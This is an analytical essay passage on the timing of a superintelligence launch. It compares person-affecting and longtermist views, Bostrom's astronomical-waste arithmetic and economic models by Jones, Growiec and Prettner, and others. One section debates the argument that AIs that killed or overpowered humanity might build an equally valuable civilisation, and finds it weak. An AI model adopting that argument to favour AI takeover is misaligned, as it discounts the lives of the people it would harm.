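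The first reader has a point about force, because a ban stops people who are willing to help. But heart disease already threatens the people it would kill during a pause, while a failed launch would kill healthy people who had refused the gamble. Most accounts of consent treat imposing a new danger as the more serious act. That supports Häggström's demand, though it leaves open how many deaths a majority may allow by waiting.

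### What people say they want

Häggström guesses that if the average person were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would react with disbelief at the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but many people seem to have little interest in very long lives. One reader of Bostrom's paper observed that societies give extreme longevity almost no priority, and that people often regard the wish for it as a neurosis of the very rich. Another reader thought that many religious and conservative people would find such a future repellent.

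Someone who wanted to launch anyway could say that these people misunderstand their own interests and would welcome a long life once they were healthy enough to enjoy it. That might be true of some of them. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject every form of it, but he rejects exposing people to a large chance of death for a benefit they say they don't want.

Bostrom gives several reasons why stated preferences may differ from self-interest. People disagree about how dangerous AI is and how good life would be afterwards. They care about relatives and future generations, and some stand to gain money or fame from an early launch. Others may give the answer that sounds respectable. Emma Pierson, the scientist whose inherited mutation gives her a very high risk of cancer, hopes that more advanced AI will come late, although Bostrom's argument implies that people in her position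 would favour speed.

The wording of a poll matters for the same reasons. A large majority could support making companies slow down until AI is safe if the question leaves out the losses from waiting, and a large majority, possibly including many of the same people, could oppose governments delaying cures if the question leaves out the danger. A more useful question would include the chance that everyone dies, the life that survivors could expect, and how much a delay would change both.

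Pollsters would then have to choose the numbers, and experts do not agree on them. In the latest survey of AI researchers, a quarter put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. Under the table's assumptions, a 50-year-old who believed the risk was 1% should want an immediate launch, while one who believed it was 25% should want to wait nearly ten years. A poll could show whether a majority would accept a stated risk for a stated benefit, and how the old and the young differ, but not what the real risk is or whether a majority has the right to accept it on behalf of everyone else.

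## How does the answer change when future generations count?

Bostrom's timing model counts only people now alive. Häggström finds this very uncharacteristic of him, because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a chief moral concern. If future people count equally, the risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay can fall from half a percentage point or more to a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

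### What a second of delay loses

That figure comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He argues that most of the stars' energy is going to waste, and that an advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and use it to support people. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars, and supposes that each could sustain 10 billion people. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second that settlement is delayed, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.

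Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" gives a cautious estimate of the potential lives lost by delaying space colonization. If computers can run human minds, each star could power about 10⁴² operations a second, and a mind needs about 10¹⁷. With about 10¹³ stars in our local supercluster, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, though he admits that these numbers seem to support building advanced technology as fast as possible. A catastrophe that ended humanity would lose all of those lives, whereas a delay would lose only the ones that would have come first. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades.

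He does not show the calculation, but a simple version gives the same result. If the settled future would last a billion years, with each year equally good, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. One percentage point of existential risk would lose a hundredth of the total in expectation, as much as a delay of 10 million years. A one-year delay would therefore break even if it reduced existential risk by one in a billion, or 0.0000001 percentage points.

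The number of people per star doesn't affect the break-even point, because it multiplies the loss from waiting and the loss from a catastrophe equally. A reader who thinks 10²³ people is absurd can use a much smaller number and get the same break-even point, provided the future lasts just as long.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss caused by delay, but many writers now use it for the loss if humanity never expands into space. People who cite it against speeding up AI usually have the newer meaning in mind.

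In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), Bostrom recommends "maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, but warns that it is not a valid moral principle in itself. Strong longtermists hold that what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it a natural thought that strong longtermists should work only on existential risk.

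### How long would the future have to be?

The break-even point of one in a billion depends on the future being extremely long. According to *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if humanity's current period of danger lasts less than 50 centuries and the risk afterwards stays below 1% a century. Thorstad considers three arguments for expecting this and finds none convincing.

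If the risk after a successful launch stayed at 1% a century, civilisation could expect to last about 10,000 more years, and the break-even risk reduction would be about 0.01 percentage points. At 10% a century, the break-even reduction would be about 0.1 points. Both are well below the break-even point for people now alive, but they are a hundred thousand and a million times the 2003 figure, respectively.

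Discounting the future has a similar effect. A discount rate of 0.1% a year makes an endless future worth about 1,000 years, which again gives a break-even point of 0.1 percentage points. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, and Bostrom says that some discounting would not change his conclusion. It would still change how much delay a given reduction in risk justifies.

Delay may also sacrifice less than he assumes. A year's delay shortens the settled future only if that future ends at a fixed time, such as when the last usable stars burn out. If civilisation would instead end a certain time after it matured, the delay would postpone the end by a year too, and nothing would be lost.

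Superintelligence could make the future long by protecting humanity from other dangers. Someone who wants an early launch for this reason should also accept that a failed launch could destroy a very long future.

### One delay and four verdicts

Bostrom's 2003 paper already says that the answer changes if only people now alive count. If none of them will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom calls preventing this very important, but comparable to fighting poverty and disease. But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of dramatic life extension within their lifetimes below 1%. Present people could gain so much from it that someone who counts only them must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, which he says should lead that person to emphasise speed. The 2026 model quantifies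 this trade-off, so the two papers are consistent.

An advocate of a slowdown who holds mostly longtermist views falls between these extremes. If human deaths were the only harm from delay, the advocate would accept a year's delay to remove 0.002 points of existential risk. This threshold is far above one in a billion because the advocate gives some weight to the ordinary moral view that deaths during the delay matter in themselves.

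The advocate's other figure, 0.1 points, allows for wars, pandemics and other upheavals during the delay. It applies if governments, at least in the United States, are already taking strong action against the danger. An upheaval could leave AI in the hands of a less careful government. The advocate puts the chance of one at around 1% a year, so if it would raise the risk from AI by 10 points, the expected increase is 0.1 points a year. The 0.002 figure is the right one for anyone who has already subtracted such dangers from the risk that a delay removes, because using 0.1 would count them twice.

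The table applies these figures to a one-year delay that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. A delay would have this effect if the probability started at 20% and a year of safety progress reduced it by 1.5% of its value.

| What counts | Break-even risk reduction, in points | Is removing 0.3 points enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might live over the next billion years | 0.0000001 | Yes, 3 million times over |
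| Mostly the far future, with some weight on deaths during the delay | 0.002 | Yes, 150 times over |
| The same, allowing for upheavals during the delay | 0.1 | Yes, 3 times over |
| People now alive, if success brings very long lives | 0.5 to 1.9 | No |

The last row comes from the timing model. At a 20% risk, the break-even point is about 0.5 points with the current death rate and 1.9 with the higher rate that Bostrom uses.

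One critic thought even a 0.1% risk of extinction was too high for a society to accept, and doubted that any government would knowingly take it to get advanced AI a year sooner. The advocate replied that governments already accept large risks from nuclear weapons. People may also judge the same risk differently depending on whether they add it by speeding up or fail to remove it by not slowing down.

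### Children and grandchildren

Most people neither count only those alive today nor give equal weight to everyone in the next billion years. One intermediate view counts everyone alive at the launch, including children born during the wait. This changes the best launch date only modestly. Births replace the people who die, so the group doesn't grow older during the wait, and its death rate stays near the present level. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait lengthens from 8 to 10 years to about 11.

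A strict person-affecting view gives children not yet conceived no weight when choosing the launch date. Bostrom explains in a note that any action with a large effect on the future also changes who is conceived. An early launch and a late one would therefore lead to different children, so neither date makes any particular child better off. Many people will find this argument too clever, since a failed launch would kill whichever children had been born.

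Another view also counts the children whom a catastrophe would prevent from being born. Suppose it counts one further generation, as large as today's population, that would be born regardless of the launch date. A catastrophe then destroys twice as much, while the number of people who die waiting stays the same. The break-even point falls from about 0.53 points to about 0.26, so the delay that removes 0.3 points becomes worthwhile. Lowering the break-even point to 0.002 points would take more than 260 generations of the same size.

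The advocate of 0.1 points argued that ordinary morality leads to a similar figure, because people care more about their children growing up than about defeating old age. The figure can be reached by taking the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and halving it to allow for concern for children. An opponent thought common sense was closer to 1 point, since societies spend enormous sums on keeping older people alive and very little on preventing extinction. The advocate partly agreed. Such spending is poor evidence for either figure, because few voters have had to choose between the two aims.

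### Why the wait still ends

Even a break-even point close to zero doesn't favour waiting forever, because humanity may suffer some other existential catastrophe while it waits. Binder (2021) built a model, which Bostrom describes as minimalist, that weighs the danger of the launch against other existential risks that accumulate every year until then. The aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives both, assuming a successful launch removes the other risks.

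Let h be the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. The chance of reaching a good future by launching after t years is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Here the first factor is the chance of getting through the wait and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting helps as long as safety work raises the chance of success, in proportion, by more than h a year. If p falls at the continuous rate r, the wait should end when

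p = h / (h + r)

This has nearly the same form as the rule for people now alive, but it uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out instead of the yearly chance that a person dies. The chance for humanity is far lower, so the wait is longer. The table shows the results if safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year.

| Yearly existential risk from other causes | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Risk at launch |
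|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 62 years | 71 years | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8 years | 17 years | 8.7% |

If the starting risk from AI is 20% and other risks add 0.1% a year, launching immediately gives an 80% chance of a good future. Waiting 29 years raises that to about 96%, and waiting a century gives about 90%. After roughly 220 years the chance is back to 80%, and any further wait is worse than having launched at the start. If the yearly risk from other causes never approaches zero, some other catastrophe will eventually happen, however small that risk is, so even a very dangerous launch is better than never launching.

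At the death rates used earlier, between a quarter and a third of people now alive would die during the 29-year wait before launch. Most of the safety gain would come sooner, since a 15-year wait already gives a chance of about 94%.

The two moral views differ most when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by only 1% a year, an immediate launch is best for people now alive, whereas Binder's model, with h at 0.1%, gives a wait of almost 80 years.

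The model also implies that actors who care mainly about their own survival will launch too early. A government that fears a nuclear attack might face a yearly danger of 1% even if humanity as a whole faces 0.1%. It would launch once the risk from launching fell to 8.7%, though humanity should wait until it fell to 0.9%. A new safety technique that lowered that risk from 12% to 8% could therefore make the world less safe, because such a government would then launch instead of waiting.

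### Other dangerous technologies

The best wait depends heavily on h, which McAleese (2022) tried to estimate in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He starts with dangers that persist from year to year, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change. Using figures from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, he finds that these add up to a risk of about 0.003% a year. He guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. On these estimates, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

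McAleese infers that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk. But at 0.003% a year, the risk over 1,000 years adds up to about 3 percentage points, which is large on an impersonal view. Waiting that long makes sense only if the risk from launching would otherwise stay well above 3 points.

New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that launching advanced AI earlier might reduce the total risk if these other dangers are greater than the danger from AI or are growing.

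Comparing the totals makes the case for haste look stronger than it is. A year's delay exposes humanity to one more year of the other dangers, and 8% spread evenly over a century is about 0.08 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the one point McAleese expects safety research to remove. But the danger will not be spread evenly. If a delay includes the year when engineered pandemics become easy to cause, it might add 3 points at once. Someone with good reason to expect this in a particular year would want AI to arrive before then.

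The order in which technologies arrive matters too. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom argued that humanity would do better to face superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build machines atom by atom. A well-behaved superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safe. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk and nanotechnology 5%. If AI comes first and then prevents the other danger, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 14.5%.

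Hurrying AI so that it arrives before the other technologies would pay off only if the rush left the risk from AI below 14.5%. McAleese points out that slowing the other technologies would produce the same order without losing time for safety research, though he admits that this would take a great deal of international coordination. Countries that could not agree to delay AI might find it no easier to agree to slow biotechnology, which has far more users.

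### If AIs inherit the future

Some opponents of delay accept that the far future matters but still reject the longtermist case for slowing down. They argue that a giant asteroid would leave nobody to settle the stars, whereas AIs that had killed or overpowered humanity could build a civilisation of their own. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally has no reason to favour one species over another, so if those AIs had experiences that mattered morally, their civilisation might contain as much good as a human one.

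These opponents suspect that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. They agree that an AI takeover could be a disaster for the people alive at the time. But if it would not make the far future worse, only those people's interests are left to weigh, and they have much to gain from getting advanced AI sooner.

The 2003 paper gives this argument some support, because the larger of its two estimates counts minds that run on computers. Bostrom's 2014 definition of existential risk is also compatible with it. Under that definition, a civilisation fails if it reaches the resources of space but does not use them for beneficial purposes, so whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on what the AIs do afterwards.

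Defenders of delay reply that equal value is a strong claim that needs evidence. The AIs might have no experiences, or they might care about nothing that people value and fill the galaxy with something worthless. Opponents answer that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could also turn out better than a human one. They add that people disagree widely about values, so "our values" is a poor standard.

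The argument needs more than the possibility that AI lives have value. Let s be the expected value of a future after a takeover, as a share of the value of a future that follows a successful launch. A takeover then destroys only 1 − s of the total, and the break-even point is the 2003 figure divided by 1 − s:

- If s is 0.5, the break-even point doubles to two in a billion.
- If s is 0.99, it is one in 10 million.
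- To raise it to 0.1 percentage points, s would have to be 0.999999.

The longtermist case for delay remains almost intact if an AI civilisation would be half as good as a human one, or even 99% as good. The far future stops affecting the decision only if the two are worth almost exactly the same. If AIs would do better, a takeover would improve the far future. Not knowing which is better does not show that they have equal expected value.

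There is also a reason to expect s to be below 1. After a successful launch, the future could include AIs too, and people would have had some chance to learn which of them are conscious and what makes their lives go well. A takeover would leave these questions to systems that were already not doing what their makers intended. That makes exact equality an odd assumption, though it doesn't prove that their civilisation would be worse. A delay could also give researchers time to study consciousness in AI before anyone makes an irreversible choice.

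### Can anyone predict effects that far ahead?

A broader objection is that nobody can foresee the effects of today's choices over millions of years, so the decision should not rest on the far future. Bostrom lends this some support in his talk, where he describes chains of arguments in which each new consideration reverses the previous conclusion. For example, nanotechnology seems worth funding because of its benefits, then not worth funding because of its dangers, then worth funding again because irresponsible people would otherwise develop it first. He thinks utilitarians are especially prone to such reversals because most of what they care about lies far outside human experience.

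Extinction is a partial exception because, as Bostrom says, an extinct species tends to stay extinct. If an AI launch killed everyone today, there would be no people in the year 3000, however hard the politics of that time are to forecast. It is still uncertain whether the future it prevented would have been good. Bostrom assumes that it would, reasoning that most people already consider human lives worth living and that an advanced civilisation could surely provide lives at least as good.

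The objection is stronger against the claim that a particular delay would lower the risk. When the break-even point is almost zero, the benefits lost hardly matter, and the case for a delay depends almost entirely on whether it reduces existential risk on balance. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a pause would remove 0.3 points of risk and a 40% chance that it would add 0.5, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers. The pause would then raise the expected risk by 0.02 points, so a longtermist should oppose it. Longtermists can therefore disagree about a proposed delay as sharply as anyone else.

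### Deciding without a settled moral view

Many people find both views partly convincing, and they may not need to choose between them, because the views often agree. At a starting AI risk of 20%, with the current death rate and other existential risks of 0.1% a year, the impersonal view favours a year's delay if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.08 percentage points. If only people now alive count, the threshold is about 0.53 points. Both views therefore support waiting if a year of safety work is expected to remove 2 points of risk, and oppose it if the work is expected to remove none.

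If the estimate falls in between, one option is to add up the lives at stake on each view, weighted by how likely the view is to be correct. For people now alive, the delay that removes 0.3 points of risk causes a net loss equivalent to about 19 million long lives. On the impersonal view, it adds 0.3 points to the chance of a future with at least 10²³ people alive at any one time. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the impersonal view is right would be enough to favour the delay. Few people would accept that a theory they consider almost certainly false should decide the matter because it puts more lives at stake. The same method would also require them to follow any even stranger theory that put still more lives at stake.

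Another option is to put the views on a common scale, so that the difference between a successful launch and a catastrophe counts equally under each. The break-even point is then roughly the average of the two views' break-even points, weighted by confidence in each view. For someone equally confident in both, a year's delay would need to remove about 0.3 points of risk to break even, so the delay in the example is a borderline case. No choice of scale is neutral, but this one prevents the size of the future from determining the answer by itself.

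The same scaling gives a compromise date. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is between 8 and 10 years for people now alive and 29 years on the impersonal view. For someone who gives the two views equal weight, the best wait is about 13 or 14 years, by which time the risk from AI is about 5%.

Some measures help whether or not future generations count. Work against engineered pandemics would make the wait for advanced AI safer for everyone. McAleese recommends research on AI safety and other existential risks because it is likely to help whichever arrival date turns out to be best.

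## What do economists' models of growth and extinction risk find?

Bostrom measures the benefits of advanced AI mainly in years of life. Economists usually start from income and ask how much danger people should accept to become richer. Charles Jones of Stanford University (not the Jones whose formula for faster research appeared earlier) built a much-cited model of this kind. He presented it in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and a journal published a revised version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The figures below come from the working paper.

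### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines a planner who acts for everyone and can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow quickly. In each year that it runs, the AI also has a small chance of killing everyone. The planner decides in advance how many years, T, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If a is the yearly growth and δ the yearly extinction risk, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and each survivor then consumes c = c₀e^(aT) every year, where c₀ is consumption today. The planner maximises

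e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(aT))

Here u(c) is the utility, or well-being, of a person who consumes c in a year, and being dead counts as zero. Population size and the discount rate scale the gains and losses equally, so neither affects the choice.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a proportion a. That adds a × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar. It also brings a chance δ of losing u(c) altogether. The planner should keep going while the gain exceeds the expected loss, which means while

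u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < a / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average consumption. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. The planner should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

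How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called *curvature*. At a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c/c₀) years of consumption. The planner stops when this value reaches 10, which happens when consumption is 55 times today's level, after 40 years of 10% growth. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 7c/c₀ − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner therefore stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4%. At a curvature of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk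 of about 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on at any of these curvatures. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so his results are not a guide to how long to run a real system. But they show that a small difference in the assumed risk can change the planner's choice from 40 years of use to none.

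Curvature matters so much because it determines whether there is a limit to how much utility people can gain from consuming more. At a curvature of 2, if an average year of life today has a utility of 6, infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. With logarithmic utility, which is a curvature of 1, there is no limit, so a planner offered infinite consumption would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses curvature values above 1.

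By the same reasoning, richer people have more to lose, because their lives are worth more to them in dollars and another 10% of income adds less to their well-being. At a curvature of 2, someone with half the average consumption would run the AI for about 11 years and accept a risk of 11%, while someone with twice the average would never switch it on. Like Bostrom's argument about rich and poor, this assumes that everyone shares in the gains.

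### Longer lives count for more than growth

In a second model, the planner chooses once between adopting the AI and never having it. Adoption brings a one-off risk of killing everyone, and Jones asks how large that risk can be before the planner should refuse. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so the average life lasts 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also halve, which would double the average life to 200 years.

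| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a utility curvature of 2, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable extinction risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but a second century of life can be as good as the first. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units".

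The figures above 25% arise because halving the death rate justifies a 25% risk by itself, before any gain in income. With a discount rate of 1% and a death rate of 1%, a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50 undiscounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Fifty is a quarter less than 67, so a person would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction in exchange for the lower death rate. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), which summarises and extends the work for non-economists, gives the same 25% for a revised version of the model.

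If AI cut the death rate enough for people to live 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 would rise to about 50%. Bostrom's figure is 97%, and the difference comes mainly from the 1% discount rate.

The second model holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives also make the population grow faster forever. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a LessWrong forum post, objects that an AI able to double lifespans would surely affect births too, and models population growth directly. If AI raises that growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's original model. If additional people count for progressively less, it falls to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly their weight declines. Some of the tolerance for risk therefore comes from the value placed on extra people, and moral views on that differ sharply.

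Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also reduces deaths. With infinite consumption, a curvature of 2 and no change in deaths, cutting the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves deaths, the same cut raises it from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would enjoy the longer lives. This need not contradict the longtermist case for waiting, because the alternative in this model is never to have AI, which deprives all future generations of their second century of life. If AI could come ten years later and bring the same longer lives, only ten years of that benefit would be lost.

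### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also compare AI with never having it, and their planner accepts far less danger. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption grows by 30%, roughly the pace at which computing power has become cheaper. They count no gain in lifespan. At a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts these chances of immediate extinction:

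- 45% with logarithmic utility
- 0.28% at a curvature of 1.5, their preferred kind of case (the text once misprints this as 0.0028%)
- about 0.001% at a curvature of 2

The last figure is several thousand times smaller than the 4.9% that Jones finds at the same curvature, even though the AI here brings three times as much growth. Most of the gap comes from how the two papers value a life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so they are so close to the upper limit of utility that more wealth can hardly help them. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $24 million for an average American. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption instead, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 16% rather than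 0.28%.

Their low figures are therefore poor evidence that almost no risk is acceptable. The dependence on curvature is better supported, because it appears in both papers.

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to kill everyone, but only after some years of rapid growth. At a curvature of 1.5, the planner would accept this if extinction were at least 196 years away. With logarithmic utility, 42 years would be enough. Few people would accept either bargain. The planner does so largely because of the discount rate. At 3% a year, everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28% of the total. Someone who rejects such a bargain should also distrust what the same discount rate implies about immediate risks.

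Both papers treat a risk to humanity much like a risk to an individual. Growiec and Prettner accept, however, that people may fear extinction more. They also expect a few politicians and company heads to make the real decision, and these people may be much less cautious than the public.

### Letting the planner wait

As in Bostrom's model, AI may be worth postponing even if it is better than no AI. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and only then to apply calculations like his. He doesn't work out how long the delay should be, but we can do so by adding one assumption to his second model. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% of its current level each year, while ordinary growth and mortality continue.

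| Curvature and benefits of AI | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Best wait from 20% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01, 10% growth and half the deaths | 57% | 8 years | 9% |
| 2, 10% growth and half the deaths | 29% | 13 years | 5% |
| 2, 10% growth only | 4.9% | 30 years | 0.9% |

The first column of figures is from the working paper, and the other two follow from the added assumption about safety. In the first two rows, the planner facing a 20% risk would rather launch today than never launch, but would prefer to wait and launch later. The 57% and 29% limits only compare launching today with never launching, so they aren't arguments against a pause. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the planner in the second row would launch immediately.

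Houlden instead extends the first model, in which the planner can switch the AI off again. He first lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, whereas the original model assumes no growth without it. This makes AI less attractive, because people now get richer even if the planner refuses it. In the case closest to logarithmic utility, with 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. At a curvature of 2, the original model has the planner run the AI for 4.5 years, but with the 2% growth it is not worth switching on at any discount rate below 7%.

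Houlden then assumes that a pause reduces the yearly risk from an AI that brings 30% growth. In the most favourable case he tried, a six-month pause raised the expected value of the future by 3.27%, while in other cases the pause lowered that value by up to about 0.4%. For longer pauses, his original table suggested that waiting was often pointless. In August 2025 he reported that an error had caused his code to return solutions that were only locally optimal, and that new code found worthwhile pauses where the table had shown none.

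A separate calculation on the same assumptions supports the correction. With a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk that starts at 1% and falls by about 10% for each year of pause, the best pause is roughly 14 years at a discount rate of 2% and 5 years at 4%. The longer pause makes the AI safe enough for the planner to run it for about six years, compared with two and a half without a pause, and total risk still falls from 2.4% to 1.5%.

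### Hurrying through danger, or learning first

According to the summary in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", with enough technology to endanger itself but too little wealth to spend adequately on safety. Faster growth might then be safer, because people would get through this period sooner.

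Suppose the dangerous period lasts until income has quadrupled, and carries an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At 2% growth, the period lasts about 70 years and the total risk is nearly 7%. At 10% growth, it lasts about 14 years and the total risk is 1.4%. Under these assumptions, a pause that kept growth at 2% would leave humanity exposed for longer.

Growth alone doesn't ensure safety, though. In the model, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, the yearly risk rises with consumption and falls as society devotes more of its output to protection. Humanity survives in the long run only if the share of output it consumes shrinks towards zero fast enough. In an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, risk rises and then falls as people grow richer and put more effort into safety, unless something such as a failure to coordinate stops them from doing so.

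The argument also applies only to dangers that last as long as the period does. If launching superintelligence is itself risky, launching it sooner doesn't reduce that risk, and hurrying may increase it. In the example, fast growth removes about 5 points of other risk, so an AI that brought that growth but added 10 points of its own would increase total risk. The model is therefore a weak reason to hurry the most dangerous technology.

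According to Jones's summary, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are irreversible. Suppose, for example, that a new technology is equally likely to be harmless and worth $10 billion or to cause $6 billion of irreversible damage. Adopting it now is worth $2 billion on average. If a year of testing would reveal which it is but reduce the benefits by $1 billion, waiting is worth $4.5 billion on average, because society gains $9 billion if the technology is harmless and rejects it otherwise.

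If users could stop after losing only $0.6 billion, adopting at once would be worth $4.7 billion, so they should try it. They can't limit their losses this way if the harm is irreversible, with extinction as the extreme case. Even then, the value of waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime. If the harm could be discovered only through real use, introducing the technology gradually would be better than pausing completely.

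### How much should safety cost?

In his 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He uses the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This is a price for reducing risk, so it doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for $10 million.

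At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that amount would justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year if the spending removed the whole risk. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in the face of a death rate of about 0.3%, though he adds that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

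The money may achieve less than that, so his rule for the best share of output, s, includes its effectiveness:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × extinction risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 for an average American. With deliberately low figures of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for risk, the three multiply to 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of output.

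Optimal spending is much higher in the full calibration. It assumes a 1% risk of extinction, arriving after ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of this risk. Spending one year's entire output would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, or over $13,000 a year per American, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

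| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of yearly output |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

All but the last row ignore future generations, so the case for heavy spending doesn't depend on longtermism. The spending does have to reduce the risk, though, and nobody knows how much risk a given budget would remove. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and the effectiveness of spending over a wide range. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% of output in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, where the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce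 it. The average is less informative than that spread because it reflects the ranges he chose.

### Can money replace time?

The 2025 paper can't show whether a large budget would make a delay unnecessary, because its formula assumes that money and time are interchangeable. The risk removed depends only on the total spent, so more time helps only by allowing more spending, and spending 20% of output for five years removes as much risk as spending 10% for ten.

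This is a fair approximation for safety work that extra staff and computing power can speed up. For other work, researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. New specialists also take years to train, and a budget of 16% of output would be far more than the field could use soon.

Suppose safety research can make good use of only 2% of output a year. By the same formula, five years of spending removes about 7% of the removable risk, and fifteen years removes 19%. If the total risk were 20% and half of it were removable, the ten additional years would lower the total risk by 1.2 percentage points. That modest reduction would not justify a decade's delay for people now alive who expected AI to greatly lengthen their lives, but it could for a planner who gave great weight to future generations.

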